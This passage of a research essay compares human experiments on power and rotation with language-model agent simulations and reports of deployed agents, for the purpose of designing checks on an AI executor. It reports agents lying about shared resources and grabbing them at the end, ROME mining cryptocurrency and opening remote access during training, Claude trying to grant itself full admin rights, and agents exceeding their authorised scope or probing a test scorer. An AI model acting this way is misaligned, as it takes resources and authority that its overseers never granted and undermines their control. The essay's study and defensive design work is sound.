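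If Posner and Vermeule are even half right, a group of agents will be harder to restrain than a government, because it has no voters or press to punish an executor for ignoring the adjudicator. It also has no counterpart to large street protests, the most effective check according to Versteeg and colleagues. Only the principal could apply that kind of pressure, and it may not be watching. The company running the agents does have one option that Congress lacks. It can use a payment service outside the executor's control that declines any transfer the rule-maker hasn't approved, whereas someone has to enforce a statute after an official has broken it.

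## Laboratory experiments with people on power, rotation and gridlock

Few pairs of historical cases differ in only one rule, but an experimenter can create such a pair by running the same game twice and changing one rule.

### A shared fund and a player who moves last

In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) tested what happens to a shared fund when one player chooses after seeing everyone else's choices. They put 280 undergraduates at two American universities into anonymous groups of four, and each group played once for real money.

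In the contribution version, each of four players starts with $10 and decides how much to put into a group fund. The experimenters triple the fund and divide it equally, so each contributed dollar returns 75 cents to every player, including the one who gave it. The group ends up with $120 if everyone contributes everything and $40 if nobody contributes. But a player who cares only about money should contribute nothing, because keeping a dollar leaves that player 25 cents better off than contributing it.

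The withdrawal version offers the same final earnings, but the fund begins with $120 and players decide how much to take out. A player receives only $1 for each $3 withdrawn, and an ordinary player may withdraw at most $30. The group shares whatever remains in the fund.

Cox and colleagues ran both versions with three distributions of power. In the baseline games, all four players choose at once. In the boss games, three players choose first, then the boss sees the result and chooses under the same limits. In the king games, the king also chooses last but may take everything that remains. Since a boss and a king differ only in how much they may take, comparing them is a fairly direct test of capping what the last player may take.

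The cap mattered a great deal in the withdrawal version. The first three players each left, on average, $13.41 of the $30 they could have taken. Kings then withdrew about $48, which is $18 more than the limit for everybody else. These averages imply that a group with a king earned about $55, not far above the minimum of $40. Withdrawing $48 made a king only about $4 richer and each of the other players about $12 poorer. Groups with a boss did about as well as groups of equals, so moving last did little damage in this version when the last player's withdrawals were capped.

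The evidence for a cap is weaker in the contribution version. Based on average choices, groups earned about $80 with a boss and $71 with a king, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups with a boss also did somewhat worse than groups of equals.

Some of the loss under kings came from the players who chose first, who put in less, or left less, than players in the baseline did, presumably because they expected the king to take it. After adjusting for the type of game, Cox and colleagues found no significant link between how much the first players left in the fund and what the last player did.

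Kings took much less in the contribution version, an average of 63 cents, although the money at stake was the same. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. A contribution comes out of the giver's own $10, so the king may treat it as a gift and feel some obligation. In the withdrawal version, the king sees other players taking from a fund that was full when the game began. If the same were true of the cloud company's executor, it would behave better when another role transferred credits to it from a separate account than when it could draw on a common pool. It is far from clear that a language model would feel the obligation, though.

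The comparison between the two kinds of king also needs some caution, because the researchers doubled the number of groups in both king games after noticing a striking difference between them. This was a sensible check against being misled by a small sample, but adding data after seeing a difference makes false positives more likely with the usual significance tests. *Power Asymmetry in Repeated Play of Provision and Appropriation Games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2022) supports the general pattern. This follow-up again found that unequal power reduced what people allocated to the group, and that it did more harm when players were taking from an existing fund.

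### Separating bribers from officials

Term limits remove a leader from office, which can tempt the leader to take more before leaving. In a milder form of rotation, everyone keeps their job but deals with different people. In 1998, Germany's federal government issued a directive calling for staff rotation in posts vulnerable to corruption. Abbink (1999) tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn in *Staff Rotation*. The journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, appeared in 2004.

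Each round of the game pairs a "firm" with an "official". The firm may offer a bribe of 1 to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and pays a fee of 2 talers for making the offer. If the official accepts, the experimenter triples the bribe. The official then chooses between an honest decision, which pays both players 36 talers before any bribe, and a corrupt one, which pays the firm 56 and the official 30. A corrupt decision also takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Each time an official accepts a bribe, there is a 0.3 percent risk of "sudden death", in which both players lose everything they have earned and leave the game. If a pair exchanged a bribe in all 30 rounds, their total risk would be nearly 9 percent. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery.

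A bribe of 6 talers shows why the relationship matters:

| | Firm's payoff | Official's payoff | Loss to the 16 others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6, corrupt decision | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Bribe of 6, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |

The official earns the most in that round by accepting the bribe and then deciding honestly, and the firm cannot enforce the deal. If the two meet again, however, the firm can stop paying. Breaking the deal then earns the official 6 extra talers once but risks losing the 12 extra talers that the arrangement brings in every later round. If the official will face a different firm next time, breaking the deal costs nothing, and a firm that realises this has little reason to offer a bribe.

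Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with 54 new participants whom the computer matched at random in every round. The average bribe offer fell 44 percent, from 2.93 talers to 1.65. Corrupt decisions fell further, from 43.3 percent of rounds to 14.3 percent, partly because officials under rotation more often received a bribe without returning the favour. They were about as likely to reject a bribe as officials in fixed pairs.

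The firms' behaviour is more direct evidence that broken relationships caused the change. In fixed pairs, firms offered 3.43 talers more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one, but under rotation they offered only 1.20 talers more. Some difference remained because a firm that had just met a corrupt official seems to have expected more from the next one.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the size of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to a real office. No ministry can give a firm a new, anonymous official for every decision. The fixed pairs and the rotating participants also came from separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to a rule, although the software and almost all of the instructions were the same. Abbink did not model the drawbacks of rotation, such as training and lost experience.

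In later experiments, rotation mostly changed what officials did, but its effect on firms varied. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020), officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers. German participants playing firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) changed the game so that officials had committed themselves to returning the favour. Rotation then had no effect on how many firms offered bribes, as one would expect if firms mainly fear that an unfamiliar official will cheat them. But officials accepted fewer bribes, which Abbink had not found, so rotation may also work for some reason other than the official's freedom to cheat.

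There is much less evidence from real offices. Abbink explains that nobody can reliably measure bribery before and after a reform, and that governments tend to introduce rotation after a scandal, when everyone is already more careful. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, describes rotation as common in customs, policing and public procurement, and the members of the World Customs Organisation recommended it in a 2003 declaration. This shows that managers believe in rotation, but it doesn't establish that rotation works.

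The cloud company probably needs to break up the relationship between the executor and the adjudicator. An adjudicator that reviews the same executor every day might learn that lenient rulings get it faster access to logs. The company could keep several adjudicators and assign one at random to each disputed change. Random assignment avoids the last-week problem because no agent leaves office, but the executor keeps all of its tools and money. It would fail if the adjudicators shared a memory, or if the executor could recognise each of them and repay favours later.

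### When people vote to remove a check

Peru's president Alberto Fujimori closed the legislature in 1992, claiming that it and the courts were blocking national reconstruction. In a poll, 71 percent of people supported the closure. Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2023) cite this case and several others in Latin America in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, but note that such cases can't establish that gridlock caused the support. They therefore designed an experiment in which people choose whether to keep a check that is blocking a reform.

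In their model, a reform is either good or bad for voters. The executive and the legislature know which, but voters know only the probability $q$ that it is good. Each branch is reformist (always for the reform), conservative (always against it) or unbiased (for it only if it is good), and voters know each branch's type. Under checks and balances, the reform passes only if both branches approve it. Under special powers, the executive decides alone but also takes an amount $r$ from voters, which represents corruption. Gridlock occurs when the executive proposes the reform and the legislature rejects it.

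Suppose the wrong policy costs a voter $a$ points. If a reformist executive faces a conservative legislature, neither proposal reveals anything about the reform, and the expected gain from granting special powers is

$$a(2q-1) - r.$$

Most participants played with $a = 80$ and $r = 24$. If the reform is 90 percent likely to be good, a voter who keeps the old policy loses 72 points on average. A voter who grants special powers loses only 32 on average, 8 from the chance that the reform is bad and 24 from corruption, and so ends up 40 points better off. If the reform is only 20 percent likely to be good, granting special powers leaves the voter 72 points worse off than keeping the old policy. The voter breaks even at 65 percent.

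When one branch is unbiased, its decision shows whether the reform is good. An unbiased executive proposes only good reforms, so overriding the legislature gains 56 points. If an unbiased legislature refuses a reform, the reform must be bad, and using special powers loses 104 points.

Forteza and colleagues ran seven treatments with 243 people at a university laboratory in Uruguay in 2019. The treatments varied the probability of a good reform, the cost of special powers (24 or 96), how often participants met gridlock during training, and the wording. Five treatments used neutral terms such as "rule 1" and "rule 2", one described the cost as corruption, and one described everything in political terms. Computer rules determined what the two branches did, and each participant chose alone in 14 scenarios. Without gridlock, special powers only add a cost, and participants chose them about 10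 percent of the time. The table gives the increase over that figure.

| Type of gridlock | Gain from special powers at a cost of 24 | Predicted effect on support | Measured effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased executive, conservative legislature | 56 | Increase | +49 |
| Both biased, reform 90 percent likely to be good | 40 | Increase | +31 |
| Both biased, reform 20 percent likely to be good | −72 | Decrease | +19 |
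| Reformist executive, unbiased legislature | −104 | Decrease | +10 |

The model's predicted order was correct, but support rose in the two situations where the model predicted it would fall. Participants were more willing to remove the check even when the legislature's refusal proved that the reform would hurt them. Raising the probability of a good reform from 20 to 90 percent made a difference of only about 10 points, which could be due to chance. Making special powers four times as expensive had no clear effect either.

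Confusion may explain part of the excess support. Almost 88 percent of answers to the first comprehension question in the main stage were correct, but the comprehension questions covered what each rule would do, not which one would pay more. Without gridlock, participants only have to notice that special powers cost something, but with gridlock they have to weigh that cost against the value of a reform. People who find this hard and guess would choose special powers half the time. Forteza and colleagues found no differences between participants who made mistakes and those who didn't, but they had too little data to detect any. The result for a reform that is 20 percent likely to be good is also the least certain of the four, because it is no longer statistically significant under a stricter analysis.

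The experimenters also asked in every scenario whether there was gridlock, which drew attention to it. They consider this a much milder prompt than a president's speeches about obstruction, and that seems right.

This result should still worry a designer who wants a strong check, because blocking something gives people a reason to remove the check, and they may not look closely at whether the block was justified. Participants who had experienced gridlock in 60 percent of training rounds were no more willing to grant special powers than those who had experienced it in 20 or 30 percent, so the experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that frustration builds up over time. But a check that blocks more often would still give people more occasions to remove it.

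In the cloud example, the company is in the voters' position. If the adjudicator refuses a database upgrade and the website slows down, the company may give the executor a general override, even though the adjudicator had found a real fault in the upgrade. Participants in Uruguay could only keep the check or give it up, but the company has options in between, such as a quick second review of the disputed change. It could also require the adjudicator to state the fault, so that a justified refusal doesn't look like obstruction.

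### From paid participants to governments and agents

In the games of Cox and colleagues and of Abbink, the rule changes would have made no difference if every player had cared only about money. Groups would have earned $40 with or without a king, and no firm would have offered a bribe in either of Abbink's treatments. The cap and the rotation affected results because real people contribute to group funds and return favours, and the rules changed how far they could trust each other to do so.

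The main obstacle to applying these numbers to AI agents is that agents may not behave like the student participants. An agent that simply maximised its score might exploit every group fund, so capping one agent's share would achieve less than it did with students. An agent that had learned human habits of reciprocity from its training text might behave more like the participants. We cannot reliably predict how either kind of agent would behave from the 67 percent fall in corrupt decisions. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts the boss and king games to language models.

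The stakes in government can be much higher than in these experiments. Participants in Uruguay earned between $3.50 and $15.40 for about 90 minutes, and those in Abbink's rotation sessions averaged 36 marks, about 18 euros. A president may be trying to stay in power for life or to stay out of prison. Larger stakes could make people greedier or more careful, so it's hard to say in which direction the laboratory results are wrong. Students also have no office or career to protect. The systematic review *Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption* (Mugellini, 2021) gives the type of laboratory participant as one possible reason why anti-corruption studies get different results.

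Kings and officials in these games could misuse the power they started with but could not add to it. No king could raise the limit on next week's withdrawals or choose who would review them, and no official could change the risk of getting caught. The Uruguayan participants could remove a check, but the executive was a computer rule that did nothing to persuade them. None of the experiments therefore let a person in the executive role attempt aggrandizement.

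## Simulated societies of language-model agents

Replacing the students with language models lets researchers run longer games and have the players vote on the rules during play. However, the simulation closest to the human games keeps the rules fixed and tests only how much a powerful agent takes.

### Bosses and kings over twelve rounds

In SovSim, which Borah published in May 2026, four copies of a language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Agents take money in multiples of $3. Whatever remains at the end of a round doubles, up to the original $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. As in the human games, three subordinates may first take up to $30 each, and then either a boss with the same limit or a king with no limit takes a turn. In another version, four equals choose at the same time.

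An agent that takes $z$ dollars, in a round that ends with $R$ dollars in the pool, scores

$$\frac{z}{3} + \frac{R}{4}.$$

Suppose the pool is full at $120 and the three subordinates take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, he scores 5 points for that money and 15 for a quarter of the remaining $60, or 20 in total. The pool then doubles to $120. If he takes all $75, he scores 25 points and the game ends, with each subordinate scoring 5 points instead of 20.

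So the king gains 5 points now and gives up about 20 in every later round. If the subordinates kept taking $15, a king who did the same for eleven rounds and grabbed everything in the twelfth would finish with 245 points instead of 25. Even a completely selfish king should therefore keep the pool alive until the end. (The group would do better still if nobody took anything, because each agent would then score 30 points a round.)

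Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. The table gives the number of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. In the last column, the king also tells the subordinates how much is in the pool and may lie about it.

| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
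| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All runs, out of 55 | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

The models date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones don't do reliably better. Only GPT-4o, one of the oldest, and Gemini 3.1 Flash, one of the newest, kept the pool from collapsing in every run with a king.

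### Why the limit helped

The pool survived every run in which GPT-5 was a boss. It survived none in which GPT-5 was a king, lasting 3.8 rounds on average. As boss, GPT-5 still took about $30 every round, the most the rules allowed, while its workers took about $9 each. Together they took about $57, and the remaining $63 was enough to refill the pool.

How low the limit must be depends on how much the workers take. When workers take $9 each, the pool refills as long as the boss takes no more than $33, so a limit of $30 was just low enough. If workers took $15 each, the limit would have to be $15. Borah tested only the $30 limit, and it failed completely for GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. Four agents who each take $30 empty the pool in one round without breaking any rule, so a company with several executors would need to cap their combined spending as well as each one's share.

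GPT-5's king took $25.80 on average in the first round, less than its boss usually took. The subordinates' behavior changed more. An equal share of what the group can safely take from a full pool is $15. GPT-5's agents took more than their equal share in about 8 percent of their decisions as workers and about 64 percent as peasants. Borah describes the peasants' written reasoning as defeatist, since they saw no point in restraint when the king could take whatever they left. The human players who chose before a king also left less in the fund. An accumulation cap may therefore work partly by assuring other agents that their restraint will not be wasted.

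Across the six models that Borah analysed most closely, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. In the 30 pairs of boss and king runs with the same random seed, the pool lasted longer under the boss in 22, equally long in seven and for less time in one.

Most of the failures don't seem to come from bad arithmetic. In a separate test, all six models chose the sustainable strategy over an immediate grab in at least 92 percent of questions. GPT-4o mini also answered every question about the sustainable share correctly, yet as king it destroyed the pool within a round or two. The labels don't explain the failures either, at least for the two models that Borah retested with "Agent D" in place of "king". GPT-4o mini still collapsed in every run, and GPT-4o survived in every run.

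Gemini 3.1 Flash is unusual. Its peasants took more than an equal share in every round, while its king did so in only one round out of twelve. The king had unlimited power over the pool but used less of it to compensate for the excess taken by the peasants.

### The last round, and lies about the pool

In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round, then took a large share. GPT-4o's king took about $15 in round 11 and about $75 in round 12. In that last round, its written reasoning began, "This is the final month, so there is no need to consider sustainability", and the peasants reasoned the same way.

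The scoring rule rewards the king for taking money in the last round, because a dollar taken then is worth a third of a point and a dollar left behind only a quarter. Hamilton feared that a president in his last term would act the same way. The result suggests that rotating an executor on a fixed date could lead to a similar grab by language models, including those that behave well until then. All the agents knew how many rounds remained, so SovSim can't show whether a random end date would have prevented it. The survival figures don't reveal the problem either, since a run can count as a full success even if the king takes most of the pool in round 12.

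In the six-model analysis, kings who could announce the size of the pool gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and in five of the six models they mostly understated it. The instructions told the king that the figure did not have to be true, and they warned the peasants as well. The false figures made no clear difference to how long the pool lasted, since it usually collapsed anyway, but they helped raise the king's share of whatever the peasants left from about 56 percent to about 65 percent. Gemini 3.1 Flash, which was not among the six, went from surviving every run to surviving none when the king could announce the pool's size.

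Borah also calls GPT-4o's king the closest to human kings, because it took $17.40 in the first round and people took an average of $18.16. That comparison looks mistaken. In the human experiment, the $18 was only what kings took above the $30 limit set for everyone else, so GPT-4o was much more restrained than the students.

Each condition had only five runs, and the effective sample may be even smaller. Borah set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so some of them, including Gemini 3.1 Flash with a king, produced the same results in all five runs. One model also played every role in a run, so these data can't show whether GPT-5's king or GPT-5's peasants did more to destroy the pool. Pairing a GPT-5 king with GPT-4o peasants would be an easy way to find out.

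SovSim's most important limitation for this question is that the king controls only a resource. It can't raise the peasants' limit, expel a peasant or pressure a judge, because the game has no judge and its rules never change. SovSim is evidence about what a model does with control of a resource, but a king that empties the pool gains no new authority.

### An index of power-seeking language

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulates something more like a government. Ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator go through ten legislative sessions. In the fourth session, the budget falls 40 percent short. In the ninth, there is a water shortage and a rumour that a council member is diverting water to political allies. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, plays the citizens, legislators and media, and GPT-4o plays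 the mediator.

The Power-Preservation Index measures misconduct. A program scans speeches, bills and media reports for language in eight categories, including manipulating the rules, suppressing the opposition, bypassing institutions and overreaching in an emergency. A proposal to ban the minority party from a debate, for example, would count as suppressing the opposition. Each match is rated low, medium or high in severity, and the index combines the matches, weighted by severity.

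The simulation has two voting systems, two constitutions and two ways of holding a debate, which makes eight possible combinations. Srinivasan and Patapati report three, all with first-past-the-post elections:

| Constitution and debate | Power-Preservation Index | Policies enacted | Change in citizen welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2 | −0.21 |
| Charter of principles, free debate | 0.92 | 6 | +0.05 |
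| Charter of principles, mediated debate | 0.45 | 9 | +0.18 |

The charter of principles halved the index, and adding a mediator brought the total reduction to about 76 percent. These effects are large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.21 or less. The results don't show what the mediator would achieve without the charter, since none of the three combinations tested that.

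It is much less clear that the index measures a tendency to seek power. Each agent follows a script with a traumatic past, a hidden agenda and "triggers" that make it lose its composure, including the phrase "emergency powers". One of the scripted beliefs is "Power is the only currency that matters". The charter then adds text to the instructions of the legislators and the executive, telling them to include minorities and put public welfare first. Both the ambition and the restraint therefore come from the prompt, so the fall from 1.85 to 0.92 may mostly show that DeepSeek-R1 follows the charter's instructions when they conflict with the script.

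The index also depends on what agents say, and SovSim gives a reason to distrust that. Two people classified samples of GPT-5's reasoning when it played a boss and judged 80 percent of them prosocial, although the boss took about the maximum in every round. A cloud executor that politely promised to respect the adjudicator while shortening the time it kept the logs would score very well on such an index. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that their index can miss subtle manipulation and that they used few random seeds.

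The number of policies enacted is a more interesting result, if it holds up. The most constrained version of the government passed nine policies, while the least constrained spent its time on threats and passed two, even though constraints might be expected to slow a government down. In the Uruguayan experiment, people were more willing to remove a check that had blocked something. A mediator that turns a refusal into an acceptable compromise would give them fewer occasions to do so. One compromise in the simulation combined a temporary wealth tax with independent audits and a sunset clause.

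The published index covers the whole society, so it doesn't show whether the prime minister gained influence over the legislators or they gained influence over the prime minister. The prime minister also lacks the kind of tools that make an executor hard to control.

### Votes that can delete an agent

Political speeches matter less in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), where a successful vote changes the agents' world. The agents live in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. They keep memories and read real news. A vote can add a rule, move shared resources, punish an agent, or create or permanently delete one. Agents can also code new tools, which everyone may use once a vote approves them.

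Five simulated worlds ran for 15 days each. Four used a single model throughout (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. All five began with the same roles and conditions, but the outcomes ranged from stable government by deliberation to the collapse of the entire population. Agents with the same model also behaved differently in the mixed world than among copies of themselves. Testing an executor alone may therefore not predict how it will behave with other agents.

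Each condition was run in only one world, though, so it's hard to know how much of the difference came from the models. A second world of Claude agents might have gone differently, since small accidents can build up over 15 days. The result is better evidence that outcomes can diverge widely than that any particular model governs well.

The voting rule has a weakness that the cloud company could easily copy by mistake. Agents can vote only at the town hall, and a proposal needs the support of 70 percent of the eligible agents present. If five agents attend, four can pass it, however many are absent. An executor that assigned work to the rule-makers could keep the sceptical ones busy during a vote. Requiring the support of 70 percent of all rule-makers, present or not, would prevent this.

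Emergence World gets another part of the design right by having its software block any tool call an agent isn't allowed to make, whatever the agent argues. But an agent's role affects only its instructions, not which tools it can use. Any agent could be an executor, so the simulation has no separate rule-maker for an executor to dominate.

### Laws that agents write as code

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) examines this kind of vote in much more detail. In its simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents fish in a lake for 12 rounds. The remaining fish double in number after each round, up to the lake's capacity, and each agent needs seven fish a round to survive. After fishing, agents may propose laws written as short computer programs. A law can change catch limits, penalties, savings, the common treasury or the membership of the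 group. Software tests each draft on a copy of the game. If a majority then approves it, the law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

Rehm tested eight models from late 2025 and 2026, most of them smaller and cheaper versions, with five runs each. In a lake with plenty of fish, nobody starved in 30 of 40 runs when the agents could make laws, compared with 21 of 40 when they couldn't. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. Making laws hardly helped in a lake whose sustainable catch falls to 28 fish, when five agents need 35. All the agents avoided starvation in one of 40 runs with lawmaking and in none without it.

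The agents thought of laws that would have helped. About one in six proposals would have removed a member named in the software's preview, but the agents passed only 1.6 percent of these. Majority voting was therefore a strong check on expulsion, and it was just as strong when the lake could feed only four of the five agents.

One variant abolishes the vote. A single agent, whom Rehm calls the dictator, can enact any valid law alone, and the software blocks any law that would remove the dictator. Nobody starved in six of these 40 runs. This looks better than one in 40, though the difference could be due to chance. Four of the six were runs of Qwen 3.5 122B and two were runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

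The word "success" can mislead here, because an agent that the dictator expels doesn't count as having starved. In the five runs with Qwen 3.5 122B, an average of only 1.8 of the five agents were still in the game at the end. Dictators also enacted slightly fewer laws per run (3.3) than agents passed by majority vote (3.7).

Another variant, which gives the agents a common reserve, worked better. The treasury starts with 100 units, enough to cover a shortfall of seven fish a round for 14 rounds. Nobody starved in 11 of 40 runs, and in ten of those all five agents remained at the end. The treasury pays out only under a law that the agents have passed, which is a simple form of purse control. The result supports keeping emergency resources with the group instead of giving one agent wider powers when supplies run short. The other 29 runs failed even though the agents could see the reserve, so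 a reserve is of limited use if the rule-makers can't agree to spend it. Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting also produced 11 successes, but all of those involved expelling members.

### Powers that take effect later

The most useful result for a study of aggrandizement is that models approved a law removing an agent more often when the removal depended on a later event. Rehm took a law from one run and changed the fish stock at which it removes an agent. In one version, the removal is immediate, so the software's preview shows which agent will be removed. In the other, it happens only if the stock later falls to 10 or below, so the preview shows no effect. Models approved the immediate removal on 8 percent of ballots and the later one on 55 percent.

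Misunderstanding explains little of the difference in approval between delayed and immediate removal. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the removal when explaining their vote. Giving voters the full code instead of a summary lowered approval to 4 percent for the immediate version and 35 percent for the delayed one. Adding a sentence that named the future victim reduced approval of the delayed removal to 33 percent, still four times the rate for an immediate one.

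Suppose the cloud executor drafts a rule that prevents the adjudicator from suspending the executor's keys while more than 5 percent of customer requests are failing. A test on a normal day would show no change, so the rule-maker would see nothing to object to. But the adjudicator would lose its power in the situation where the executor might misuse its keys. The company could guard against this by also testing every draft under a simulated outage and a simulated break-in, and listing which role loses which power in each case.

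Summaries can also mislead voters. During the games, voters saw a one-sentence summary and a list of immediate effects, but never the code. One law, which passed by three votes to two, was described as a fair lottery for staying in the group. The code contained no lottery. It ranked the agents by how long they had been in the game and removed four of the five. There is no sign that the law's author meant to deceive anyone, since it was among those removed, but the others voted on a wrong description. A rule-maker that reads only the executor's summaries could make the same mistake every week.

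Rehm's ballots also show how easily an instruction can change an agent's willingness to defend its position. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, models voted for their own removal on 34 percent of ballots. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Madison wanted each branch to have a will of its own, but much of these agents' will came from a few lines at the top of the prompt. The company should write an adjudicator's instructions itself, because whoever writes them can decide whether the adjudicator resists.

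A procedural rule also reduced approval for removing another agent. Rehm told some voters that the group could remove an agent only after a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The proposed removal met none of these conditions. Approval fell from 50 percent of ballots to 22.5 percent, a bigger drop than when voters learned that the agent would not survive for long. But the remaining approvals still violated the stated rule. An adjudicator that made this many errors would need a second reviewer, or software that rejects a removal when the required evidence is missing.

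These ballots used only two laws, and their wording may matter as much as Rehm's other changes did. The duty note, for instance, also praised the willingness to expel members and promised a reward for sacrifice, so 91 percent is probably close to the highest result such a note can produce.

### An experiment with a real executor

None of these four simulations gives one agent control of the actuators and then measures its influence on separate rule-makers and adjudicators. The dictator in the fishing game comes closest, because its laws take effect automatically and can move money or expel members. But the dictator has no separate rule-maker to persuade or adjudicator to answer to, and each agent still decides how much to fish within any limits the laws set.

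Other projects that Rehm reviews have different parts of this arrangement. In a fishing simulation by Faulkner and colleagues (2026), agents elect a leader who can steer the discussion but can't make binding decisions. *Law in Silico* (2025) leaves lawmaking to specialised legislators. AgentCity has all three roles, but according to Rehm it has not reported a completed evaluation.

Rehm's method of changing one detail on an otherwise identical ballot could fill much of this gap with little effort. A researcher could give an adjudicator the same disputed database change and the same logs a hundred times when the executor pays for the adjudicator's server time and a hundred times when it doesn't. If the adjudicator ruled against the executor 60 times without the payment and 40 times with it, the difference would measure the payment's influence. The same test would work on a rule-maker if half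 of the drafts carried the executor's name and the other half carried the company's.

The definition of aggrandizement requires lasting influence, which a single ballot can't show. To test for it, the three agents would have to work together for several simulated months, with the executor free to offer drafts, summaries and server time to the other two. The researcher could then replace the executor with a new agent and repeat the ballots to see whether the adjudicator and the rule-maker still favoured whichever agent controlled the tools and resources.

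## Observations of deployed AI agents

Several companies have published accounts of what their agents did with money, computers and permissions, though companies don't usually run agents to find out whether one will dominate the others. An agent in these accounts may have taken resources that nobody gave it, acted outside its task, or aggrandized itself by gaining power over whoever makes its rules or judges its actions.

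### Computing capacity diverted during training

ROME is an openly available model for agents that write software and run commands. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned rewards. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach an internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing capacity to earn digital money.

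ROME used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case it opened a remote-access channel from a server to an outside address. No prompt had asked for either, and the tasks didn't need them. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder, but the alarms recurred across several training runs and coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. The logs showed that ROME had started the actions itself.

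That makes this a fairly clear case of taking resources. In Borah's simulation, even the greediest king took only what the rules allowed, whereas nobody had offered ROME any processors for mining. The incident is weaker evidence that ROME had a use for what it took. The developers call such behaviours "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but they give no amounts and don't say who would have received the currency or whether ROME could have spent it. If the coins went to a stranger's wallet, they couldn't have helped ROME with any later goal, and instrumental convergence wouldn't explain the mining. A model trained on many mining scripts might also start one while trying things out.

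ROME gained no say over its developers, who later built training examples that teach an agent to choose safe actions when a task contains a hidden security risk. Their first warning of the mining came from the firewall, not from their charts of training progress. If ROME had managed the firewall as well as using the servers, as a cloud executor easily might, the mining could have continued much longer.

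### Acting beyond the task

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case in which someone at Anthropic asked Claude, the company's model, to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the entire cloud account, and an automated check blocked it. This was an authority claim, because nobody had authorised Claude to grant that much access, but it may have been innocent, since the broad role would also have let someone read the bills.

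In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them. The automated scorer was a kind of adjudicator, but only for that test, so any influence over it would have been brief.

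OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, did so 48 percent of the time, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. These results come from the developer's own test and don't measure what the models do in customers' systems. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of concerns about staying within authorised scope (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

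In April, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) announced the results of a survey of ordinary businesses. According to Claw Times, a small news site, 53 percent of the 445 IT and security professionals surveyed reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 8 percent said this never happened. Zenity, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for governing agents, so it had some interest in a high number. The 53 percent figure also covers very different events, from an agent opening the wrong folder to one deleting a database. Software normally stops an agent that lacks a permission, so many of these agents probably had more access than anybody intended.

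### How permissions grow

Measuring the growth of agents' permissions properly would require a monthly record of every permission held by one organisation's agents, including who granted and removed each one. None of the available studies has such a record. The closest figures come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software on a user's computer.

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command, and the user can write a standing rule that allows similar commands. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users have a rule that allows any command, and another 43 percent have one that allows any program in a language such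 as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.

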